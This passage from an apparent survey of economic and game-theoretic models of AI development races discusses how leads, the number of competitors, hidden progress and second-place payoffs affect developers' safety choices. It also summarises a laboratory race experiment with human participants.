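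The leader's willingness to wait also depends on the gap. With these numbers and a constant hazard, a leader that is more than about 0.29 ahead prefers to race forever. At that gap the follower earns about 42% of what the leader earns, and the leader would give up too much by waiting for it. A wide lead therefore makes this leader less cautious, because it earns more with every advance. In the Armstrong model a wide lead makes the leader safer, since speed is useful there only for staying in front. Above the upper cutoff, though, a leader at the threshold waits regardless of the gap.

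A worse second place does not necessarily encourage racing in this model either. A higher β makes each company's progress hurt its rival more, so being behind is worse. But it also makes a race between equals less profitable, which lowers the first cutoff. In the example, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers that cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25, and companies facing a hazard of 0.4 could then pace. Neither could gain a lead by breaking away, because its rival would see the move and match it immediately.

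Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, since pacing then gives up less growth. A company already far above the threshold has little reason to pause, because its existing models remain dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

### Hidden progress

AI companies often have stronger systems internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh include this in their model by assuming that a company's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay *L*. A company that secretly starts to race gains (1 − *g*)*L* on its rival before the rival can respond. The rival then races too, but it cannot make up the difference.

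In the example, the companies can sustain pacing only if the delay is at most about 0.61, which would allow a secret lead of about 0.30. With a longer delay, the extra profit from a secret lead outweighs the loss from the race that follows. If the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, the companies can sustain pacing with any delay, because racing is too dangerous to be worth a lead. Below the lower cutoff, they cannot sustain it even with a very short delay, because they would rather race.

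Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by having outside evaluators work inside the company. Their example uses invented numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly real companies would need to report.

In the older patent models, a reporting delay keeps a follower in the race by giving it a chance to catch up unseen. Without the delay, the follower gives up and the leader can slow down. Better information also reduces racing when the companies share a danger, but it does so by letting two active companies trust each other.

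Better information can also tempt a company to let its rival stop first. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a company that stops can never restart, and that stopping removes any further risk. If each company sees at once when the other stops, both stop at a bounded level of capability. If news travels very slowly, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because neither company expects the other to respond in time if it stops. With quicker news, racing until disaster is no longer an equilibrium, but each company would prefer to stop second and keep a small lead.

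Fudenberg and Koh also let each company suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. In a version where two rational companies would prefer to stop immediately, they race until disaster in every equilibrium if they are too suspicious of each other. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because a company loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. Still faster detection makes an early stop possible again.

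### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two equally matched rivals and finds that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy AGI.

An AGI worth *V* is safe with probability *a*, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each contender *D*. Deploying it costs *I*. If it is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of its value and the leader gets the rest. The two payoffs are

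deploy first: (1 − *S*)*aV* − (1 − *a*)*D* − *I*

wait: *SaV* − (1 − *a*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *a*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a contender compares them. If *S* is below one half, deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*a*).

Suppose that *I* = 1, *a* = 0.8, *D* = 20 and the follower gets nothing. A contender then prefers to deploy first if the AGI's value, *V*, is above 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At *V* = 4, deploying first gives −1.8 and waiting gives −4, so both contenders rush to deploy even though they expect a loss. Doubling *D* leaves the lower limit at 1.25 and raises the upper limit to 11.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

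The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one contender waits, its rival will deploy anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of catastrophe. If the rival would also hold back, waiting would lose nothing for now, and neither contender would deploy, because deploying has an expected loss of 1.8. A shared catastrophe can still affect the decision. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, disaster also ends both companies' profits, but it affects their choices because a company that slows down can change the level of danger.

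Tan makes the same point by comparing AGI with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. He justifies assuming otherwise for AGI by arguing that the race is already under way, so a contender must take its rival's acceleration as given. The model is therefore most relevant to the last moments before deployment, if one side is convinced the other is about to act. It gives much less reason to think the two sides would refuse to slow down earlier.

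The contenders must also believe that they are equally safe. If one thinks that its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the difference is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 to it. This is more than the deployment cost of 1, so it would want to go first even if the AGI were worth nothing. Its incentive to hurry grows with the size of the catastrophe it fears. Likewise, a contender that thinks its rival is safer has a reason to let the rival win.

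In this model, raising the value of second place eliminates the suicide region. With the numbers above, the follower's share *S* has to reach 44%, which makes second place worth 80% of first. A penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system also helps, because it appears in only one of the payoffs being compared and so doesn't cancel out. Tan warns that without such measures, a trailing developer might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence if it learned that the leader was almost ready.

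### When a frontrunner and a laggard would stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve the interests of two states when one is ahead. Each state either pauses or races. The frontrunner leads by Δ. If both make the same choice, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

This is a logistic curve, which gives 50% when the states are level and approaches 100% as the lead grows. A lead matters less when the uncertainty σ is large, because the laggard still has a good chance of winning.

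"Pause" here means taking full precautions, and one of the two states still wins in the end. If the winner paused, its superintelligence is safe. If it raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*B*), where *B* = 0.15/σ.

A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. The winner's advantage *W* works like enmity in the Armstrong model, so it is 1 in a winner-take-all race. A catastrophe costs both states *C*, which can be greater than 1. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state prefers to pause under these conditions:

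- If its rival pauses, *C* must be greater than *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*q*/0.15 − 1.
- If its rival races, *C* must be greater than 0.85*W*(exp(*B*) − 1)*q*/0.15 − 1.

The laggard faces a higher *q*, so it needs to fear catastrophe more than the frontrunner does before it will stop.

For example, let σ = 0.1, Δ = 0.2, *W* = 1 and *C* = 2. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time. The laggard races, because it would pause alongside the frontrunner only if *C* were above 3.56. The frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races, since that requires only a *C* above 1.35.

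| Frontrunner | Laggard | Frontrunner's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0% |
| Pauses | Races | 0.51 | 0.21 | 6% |
| Races | Pauses | 0.53 | −0.26 | 15% |
| Races | Races | 0.45 | −0.20 | 15% |

If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing. It accepts the added danger because it would otherwise probably get nothing. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

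If second place is worth at least about 34% of first place, the laggard also prefers to pause, and a mutual pause becomes the only equilibrium. The next table shows how this depends on the lead, still with *C* = 2.

| Frontrunner's lead Δ | Second place worth nothing | Second place worth 40% of first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |
| 0.1 | Both race | Both pause or both race |
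| 0.2 | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |

In a winner-take-all race, two evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause, but it breaks down when one falls slightly behind. The follower then has less to lose by racing, and the leader is not far enough ahead to ignore it. With a larger lead, the leader can safely pause alone.

The model has only one round, so if one state breaks a pause, the other cannot see this and respond. The race also ends once either state builds superintelligence, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the losing state might still build its own.

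### What a trailing party does

The models give several different predictions for a contender that is behind.

| Prediction | Model | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | Fudenberg and colleagues | Research is costly, the loser gets nothing, and the follower cannot leapfrog the leader |
| Gamble, then give up if the gap widens | Liu | Staying in is costly, and steady progress would never close the gap |
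| Catch up, then slow down | Fudenberg and Koh | Progress is profitable even in second place, and the leader is willing to wait |
| Deploy an unsafe system first | Tan | The leader is about to deploy anyway, and second place is worth almost nothing |
| Race while the leader pauses | Roussel and colleagues | Second place is worth little, and catastrophe is not costly enough to deter the laggard |
| Accept a halt while still behind | Roussel and colleagues | Second place is worth enough, or catastrophe is costly enough |

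Whether a follower gives up depends largely on what it saves by quitting. In the moratorium model, racing costs no money, so a follower with nothing to gain from second place may keep racing no matter how far behind it is. Frontier AI research is expensive, which makes quitting a more realistic choice for a company. A state that believes its security is at stake is less likely to quit over the expense.

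The models also differ on whether a trailing party would accept an agreement that freezes everyone's position. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the follower slows down only after it has caught up, so a leader that wants a joint slowdown must first give up its lead. In the moratorium model, the follower can agree to stop while it is still behind, but a follower that does not fear catastrophe enough will agree only if second place is worth having.

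## Two contenders or several

The leader-and-follower models above have only two contenders, but the real race has several. In most models of the AI race, adding contenders raises the risk of catastrophe. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on what stays fixed when a contender joins: the industry's total resources, the danger each developer adds, or the value of losing.

### More teams and closer rivals

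In the Armstrong model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and more teams usually mean a smaller lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is µ/(*n* + 1). A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting safety. The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which second place is worth half as much as first.

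| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams raise the risk of disaster in most of these cases, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Because a team in such a race cannot see how close its rivals are, it cuts safety only if its capability is below 1 + *e*(*n* − 1), which is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. When µ = 5, the best of two teams falls below this threshold 9% of the time, and the best of five about 8% of the time. The best of five also tends to fall short by less, so the overall risk is lower with five teams.

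Real developers probably can't exploit this exception. Armstrong and colleagues point out that splitting a team would help only if the new teams forgot each other's capabilities, and recommend encouraging groups to merge. Developers also publish test scores for the models they release, so each knows at least roughly how close its rivals are.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

A merger also combines the teams' computers and staff, which the Armstrong model leaves out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

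A simple lottery with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed, which initially totals 6 units. With two equal firms, one that moves a unit from safety to speed raises its chance from 50% to 57%. With four equal firms, the same move raises its chance from 25% to 36%. A firm in the four-firm race gains more because its rivals start with a larger combined chance of winning. It also has less reason to protect its own AI from failure, because that AI is less likely to arrive first. A monopoly that made the same move would only get its AI sooner.

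Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size at which the firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, and beyond it they race anyway. Extra firms can push a race past that point by raising the risk of doom. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. Tan's suicide region relies on the same reasoning, but there the size of the prize determines whether two rivals race at a loss, while for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues the number of firms can determine this.

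The effect of limiting computing power also depends on the critical size. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms put some of the extra resources into safety. In a market above the critical size, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if only a few firms are racing. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

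The effect of a new contender also depends on who it is. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could reduce the danger despite adding a contender, because it would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

### Adding companies that bring their own computers

A newcomer might instead bring its own chips and data centres. In Gan's model, each company keeps its own computing power however many others join. His baseline holds the industry's total danger fixed for a given pace of research, so each of *N* companies is responsible for 1/*N* of it.

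Gan defines a company's "hurdle" as the reduction in cumulative hazard that would persuade it to accept another month of delay, so a company with a higher hurdle is harder to slow down. The condition for a single company would be the same as for a common rule, and it gives the first row of the table.

| Companies | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to the end of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
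|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Each extra company raises the hurdle by increasing both the hazard externality and the reward for taking the prize from rivals. The second company adds by far the most risk. A fifth company leaves the risk at 81% only because the companies have no more computing power to move into research. As before, the figures depend on Gan's assumed 75% for three companies.

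A real newcomer would probably add dangerous models of its own, so Gan also considers a variant in which each company adds a fixed hazard equal to a third of the baseline total. Every company then counts the same fraction of the danger, however many rivals it has. His formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two companies, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. As the number of companies rises beyond three, each becomes slightly easier to slow down, because the prize is a smaller part of what it expects to own, so better odds of winning it matter less.

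The total risk still rises with each added company, from one to five, although Gan presents this as a numerical result and not a general theorem. The hurdle is the same for two companies as for five, so each company does the same amount of research, but five create two and a half times as much hazard. If two companies together created a 50% risk, five would create an 82% risk.

### When only the most reckless contender matters

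Polborn's earlier solo paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to his work with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. It finds that two can be the worst number of contenders. In its model, each contender chooses how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, which raises its owner's chance of winning. But a catastrophe happens if any contender exceeds an unknown danger level, which is the same for everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the contender with the loosest restrictions.

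One of Polborn's examples is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physics is the same for every country, so if one bomb failed to ignite the atmosphere, a second country could explode a bomb of the same size without adding to this risk.

A contender that is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all contenders choose the same level of restriction. With more contenders, a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, but being wiped out is just as bad, so each contender has less reason to take more risk than the others.

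This result requires the difference in value between first and second place to be no larger than the difference between second place and a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is worth 0 and first place 1, second place must be worth at least 0.5. Polborn considers this condition mild because almost nobody would give up a safe second place for a coin toss between victory and catastrophe, but a winner-take-all race violates it.

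The next table applies Polborn's formula to different values of second place. It assumes that the risk is proportional to recklessness and that each contender's chance of winning is proportional to its AI's strength.

| Second place relative to first | 2 contenders | 3 contenders | 5 contenders | 10 contenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 7% | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| Half | 14% | 14% | 12% | 8% |
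| A quarter | 23% | 25% | 23% | 17% |
| Nothing | 33% | 40% | 44% | 47% |

Extra contenders make the race safer when second place is valuable, but more dangerous when it is worth nothing. They also make the race more dangerous in most of the other models. The percentages describe the safest equilibrium. Everyone being as reckless as possible is also an equilibrium, because one contender's caution alone would not reduce the risk.

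Contenders in Polborn's model respond to extra rivals in the same way as companies in Gan's fixed-hazard variant. In both models, individual recklessness peaks at three contenders when second place is worth a quarter of first. The models give different total risks because Gan adds up the companies' hazards, while Polborn counts only the largest.

Which approach is more realistic depends on where the danger comes from. If all developers rely on the same method of controlling AI, and that method fails above some level of capability, the most advanced system determines the risk. But if a disaster can also come from one company's poor security or a mistake in training, each extra company adds to the risk. Both kinds of danger probably exist, so Polborn's result is likely to understate the risk from extra developers.

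### One unsafe team can be enough

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that teams copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating the best response. Each team either follows safety precautions and advances at speed 1, or ignores them and advances at a higher speed *s*. The first to finish wins the prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that ignores the precautions loses everything with probability *p*.

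In a short race, where the final prize matters far more than income along the way, the teams do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. At *s* = 1.5, this threshold is 33% for any number of teams.

The risk has to be much higher before safe behaviour spreads by imitation. In a group of *N* teams, a safe team gets part of the prize only if all the others are safe too, and its share is then 1/*N*. An unsafe team gets the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there are two, and so on. If every mix of safe and unsafe teams is equally likely, safety does better when

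1/*N* > (1 − *p*) × *s* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*).

At *s* = 1.5, this requires a *p* above 78% with two teams, 88% with three and 94% with five. Between 33% and these limits, the teams would be better off if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the "dilemma zone". The zone widens as teams join because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins.

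In the main version of the model, a disaster harms only the unsafe team. If it harms the other teams too, the thresholds for a short race stay the same, because a safe team that loses to an unsafe one already gets almost nothing. But the model leaves out harm to people outside the race. Including it would make safety the better collective choice at lower levels of risk, which would make the dilemma zone even wider.

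These results assume that any team may compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the teams in networks instead. A regular grid, in which every team competes with the same number of neighbours, makes almost no difference. Unsafe behaviour becomes much less common if a few teams have many competitors and most have few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could then influence all the teams through the few that have many competitors. However, the leading AI companies mostly compete with one another for the same customers, so they resemble the original model more than an uneven network.

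### Waiting for a rival to go first

A firm can also learn from its rival. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that can each deploy an AI now, or test it privately and decide later. Deployment reveals whether an AI is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm pays for part of the damage and withdraws it. If a firm deploys a safe AI first and its rival follows, the first firm keeps more than half the market.

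Suppose private tests are perfect, so a firm learns nothing extra by deploying early. Suppose also that an AI has a 35% chance of being unsafe, and that a firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe AI and loses 2 from an unsafe one. Deploying now is worth 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05, so if the two firms coordinated, they would wait.

When the firms compete, each also considers the advantage of being first. If their risks are independent, both AIs are safe 42% of the time. If the first firm then keeps 70% of the market instead of 50%, its advantage is worth 0.42 × 0.2, or about 0.08. This outweighs the loss of 0.05, so both firms deploy immediately.

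If the first firm would keep only 60%, the advantage is worth about 0.04. Each firm then waits if the other waits. But if one deploys, the other does too, because they split the early loss and each bears only 0.025. Choi and colleagues attribute this rush to the fear of missing out. The rush can happen even though the later firm's market share would be two thirds of the first firm's.

Companies that build AI in similar ways are likely to face similar risks. This makes a rush to deploy more likely, because if one firm's AI is safe, the other's probably is too, and the two will then compete for the same market. But it also means each firm can learn more about its own AI from the other's deployment. If private tests are poor, a firm may therefore prefer to let its rival go first, and sometimes neither deploys. Choi and colleagues count this as a loss when the firms would jointly earn more by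 deploying.

Such a delay could be welcome for a dangerous technology. The model has only two firms; with several, each would have more rivals to learn from and might be more tempted to wait. The model also assumes that withdrawing an unsafe AI prevents further harm. Waiting to learn from a rival's mistake makes sense when society can recover from the failure, but not when a catastrophe would destroy every firm.

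### Agreements among many contenders

Most of these models leave out how several contenders would agree to slow down and check that everyone had done so. In the stag hunt based on the RAND model, caution made sense for a country that thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to be cautious. If there were four rivals, any one of them could spoil the agreement, and their choices were independent, the country would have to be about 90% sure that each would be cautious to be two-thirds sure that all four would be. Each additional party would also mean more data centres to inspect.

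A company could instead slow down alone and hope that others follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, three evenly matched companies follow a small slowdown only if second place is worth less than a quarter of first. With *N* companies, the limit is 1/(*N* − 1)² of first place's value. Two companies always meet this condition, but the limit falls to 11% with four companies and about 6% with five.

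A large slowdown by one company lowers the risk more, but still much less than a rule for everyone would. If one of Gan's three companies cuts its capability research to the level a common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, whereas it would fall to 6% if all three followed the rule.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. It proposes new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. A small club would be easier to police than a treaty among many states, but it would have to deal with developers outside it. Companies that coordinate may also face antitrust law. Gan distinguishes a common limit on the pace of research from an agreement on prices,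 but does not claim to show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

### Company races inside a race between countries

Root models the race as a contest between two main actors, the United States and China. Gan models companies within one country and leaves out their foreign rivals. Real developers compete at both levels, so a merger can reduce the number of companies racing within a country without changing the number of countries in the race. If the United States and China each merged their laboratories into a national project, two contenders would remain, which is the worst number in Polborn's model if second place is worth at least half as much as first.

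Competition between companies can also drive the race between countries. Companies competing at home advance their country's technology even if its government has not decided to race. A foreign government may see only the progress and conclude that it faces a national effort.

However, a foreign rival limits how much a government can slow its own companies. Gan's common rule would delay the end of the race by 51 months, far longer than the estimated American lead over China. If the rule could delay American companies by no more than 12 months, the best version would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, rather than to 6%. That calculation leaves out any danger from foreign developers.

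Governments may respond to foreign competition by encouraging more companies at home. Choi and colleagues suggest that international rivalry leads national authorities to prioritize lowering barriers to entry. They offer this as one possible reason competition authorities have not systematically examined how competition affects AI safety. If two rival countries both did this, each would have more companies, and neither would necessarily gain on the other.

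### The danger of a single winner

In most of these models the safest number of developers is one, because a developer without rivals has no reason to rush. But the models include only the risk of catastrophe and leave out what a single developer might do with an AI that remained under its control.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) quotes a warning that a company with a decisive advantage could turn its economic dominance into political control and establish "a world government dictatorship". Concentration could also cause problems well before that point. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that concentrated market power in the AI industry affects how well the US government can guide the development of powerful AI.

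The weight of this objection depends on how dangerous the race is. In Gan's baseline, replacing three companies with one would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the race carried only a 25% risk, the reduction would be 21 points. A monopoly would then be worse overall if it raised the chance of an equally bad outcome, such as permanent tyranny, by more than 21 points.

Having several developers can also protect society against shared failures. Choi and colleagues warn that if banks, hospitals and other critical services rely on a few AI models, one flaw could disrupt many of them at once. Having more developers reduces this danger only if their models differ enough not to share the flaw.

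*The Polarity Problem* argues more generally that multipolar scenarios tend to be safer than unipolar ones. But polarity there refers to the number of power-seeking AGIs in the world, not the number of companies trying to build them. One company could create several AGIs, and a race among many companies could end with a single dominant AGI.

Having several contenders at the start of a race prevents a concentration of power only if more than one still matters at the end. A winner-take-all race produces one winner whether it has two contenders or five, and five may take greater risks. If second place is worth having, several developers can survive and limit one another's power, and extra contenders may even make each more careful.

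## Experiments with people and language models

The formal models differ on whether a trailing contender will give up, gamble or slow down, and on how much danger extra contenders add. Researchers have tested some of these predictions by having people, and more recently language models, play simple races for money or points. Two studies from 2026 use a game built to resemble an AI race, in which players choose between safe and unsafe development. Neither study varies what the loser gets, but one can calculate from the game's payoffs how a second prize would change the players' incentives.

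### A two-player race with a safety choice

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to act for a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the rival did.

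| Own choice | Payment if the rival is Safe | Payment if the rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further then won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 units each. The loser won no prize but kept the payments from each round.

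Choosing Unsafe created a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. A player who always chose Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a player who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

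The main analysis covers 338 people and the 2,888 decisions they made after the first round. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people chose it 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict Unsafe choices. They measured this attitude before the race by having each participant pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The gamble people picked did not predict how they played the race.

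Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later, and people chose Unsafe more often in it, at 64%. But the researchers ran the versions at different times and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the versions are not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

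### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. Exploratory findings like these are weaker evidence than a successful registered prediction, because a researcher who tries many comparisons will find some patterns by chance.

The clearest pattern is that players tended to do what their rival had just done. Fernández Domingos and Han used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round is 0.640 (p = 0.001), or 0.607 (p = 0.002) if the regression also includes the player's first move of the game. The smaller coefficient would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

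Part of this link may reflect differences between pairs rather than copying. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe. The coefficient for the rival's last move is then only 0.282 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the coefficient for each extra step of lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048) if the regression includes the player's first move. Without the first move, it is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). Under the larger estimate, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 57% chance when one step behind. A player falls one step behind by choosing Safe twice while the other chooses Unsafe twice.

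Whether players take more or less risk when they are further ahead also depends on what the players have just done. The next table shows sums of coefficients from the regression that includes the first move. A negative number means that players chose Unsafe less often when they were further ahead.

| Previous round | Coefficient for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.30 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.08 |
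| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.17 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.21 |

Players who were behind therefore took more risk only if they had just chosen Safe. Since players chose Unsafe in most rounds, the first row describes a minority of cases. In a simpler regression that estimates a single effect of position across all four situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but this is not significant either.

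These numbers may understate any tendency for the same person to take more risk when behind than when ahead. Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so the leaders include many people who would choose Unsafe in any position. Giving some players a head start at random could separate the effect of position from players' general willingness to take risks, but everyone in this experiment started level.

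Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate strategies that earn more. Players can always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with either one and then copy the rival's last move. When players strongly prefer whatever earns more, the model predicts almost constant Unsafe play at maximum risks of 10% and 60% and almost none at 90%, but people showed no such drop. The model fits the participants' choices best when imitation is so noisy that a player would adopt a strategy that earns 50 more units only 62% of the time. Payoffs evidently influenced these participants much less than they do the contenders in most formal models.

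### A risk that falls only on the winner

The setback rule gives a trailing player a reason to choose Unsafe besides the hope of catching up. A player who is sure to lose never faces the setback draw, and earns 1.4 units more per round from Unsafe than from Safe. A second-place AI developer would not be protected in this way if its own unsafe system caused a disaster. In the Armstrong model and most of the others, a catastrophe ruins the losers as well.

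The rule can make losing on purpose worthwhile. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds. A player who does the same will tie and earn 68 units, but has a 90% chance of losing them, so the expected payoff is 6.8. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe eight times finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units, with no risk of losing them. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that staying behind is safer than winning when the risk is this high. Frequent Unsafe play in the 90% version therefore doesn't show that people would accept a 90% chance of ruin to win.

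Fernández Domingos and Han also acknowledge that a setback in their game harms only the player who caused it, so the game leaves out the hazard externality in Gan's model.

### How a second prize would change the game

The following calculation is an illustration based on the published payoffs, not a result of the experiment. It assumes that the race lasts exactly nine rounds and that each player makes the same choice in every round.

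If both players choose Safe, they tie, and each gets 50 units from the prize and 9 from the rounds, or 59, with no risk. If both choose Unsafe, each gets 50 plus 18, or 68, before the setback draw. At the maximum risk of 60%, they keep this only 40% of the time, so it averages 27.2. A Safe player facing an Unsafe rival loses the race and gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The rival gets 100 plus 21.6, or 121.6, which averages 48.6 after the risk.

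A Safe player who meets an Unsafe rival therefore gives up 27.2 − 5.4 = 21.8 units by not playing Unsafe too. A second prize of more than 21.8 units would make Safe the better reply. The table shows the same calculation for the other two versions.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Second prize that makes Safe the better reply to Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
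| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 | More than 55.8 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 | More than 21.8 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 | More than 1.4 |

Without a second prize, the 60% version is a stag hunt. Safe is the better choice against a Safe rival, where it yields 59 rather than 48.6, but Unsafe is better against an Unsafe rival. A second prize worth just over a fifth of the first would make Safe better whatever the rival chose, so neither player would need to trust the other.

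In the 10% version, a second prize cannot make both players choose Safe. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earns 109.4 and Safe earns 59. A second prize changes neither figure, because the Unsafe player would finish first and the Safe player would tie. If the second prize is above 55.8, each player does better by choosing the opposite of the other, so one races and the other takes second place. A large second prize makes both players choose Safe only if the danger is also great enough to deter them from racing against a Safe rival.

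These thresholds assume that tied players share only the first prize. If they also shared the second, racing to a tie would be worth more, and the threshold in the 60% version would rise to about 27. In the 10% version, even a second prize as large as the first would fall short of the threshold.

A second prize would work less well if players could vary their choices. In the 60% version, a player who chose Unsafe eight times out of nine against a constantly Unsafe rival would lose by half a step and earn 16.6 plus the second prize. That is better than losing with nine Safe choices, which earns 5.4 plus the same prize. With a second prize above 10.6, narrowly losing would also be better than tying, so the player would stop competing for first place but still choose Unsafe almost every time.

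This problem disappears if the loser also faces the setback draw and can lose the second prize in it. In the 60% version, a second prize above 21.8 would then make nine Safe choices the best reply to a rival who always chooses Unsafe, even compared with replies that mix the two moves. A valuable second prize encourages caution in this game only when a loser who chose Unsafe can lose that prize. Liability for damage could create a similar risk for AI developers, as could a rule that shares the winner's gains only with developers that meet a safety standard.

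### Effort and cooperation in patent-race experiments

Other laboratory races have no safety choice but show how hard people try when they are ahead or behind. Zizzo (2002) tested the patent-race model of Harris and Vickers, which predicts that the leader will invest more than the follower. Leaders in the experiment invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened.

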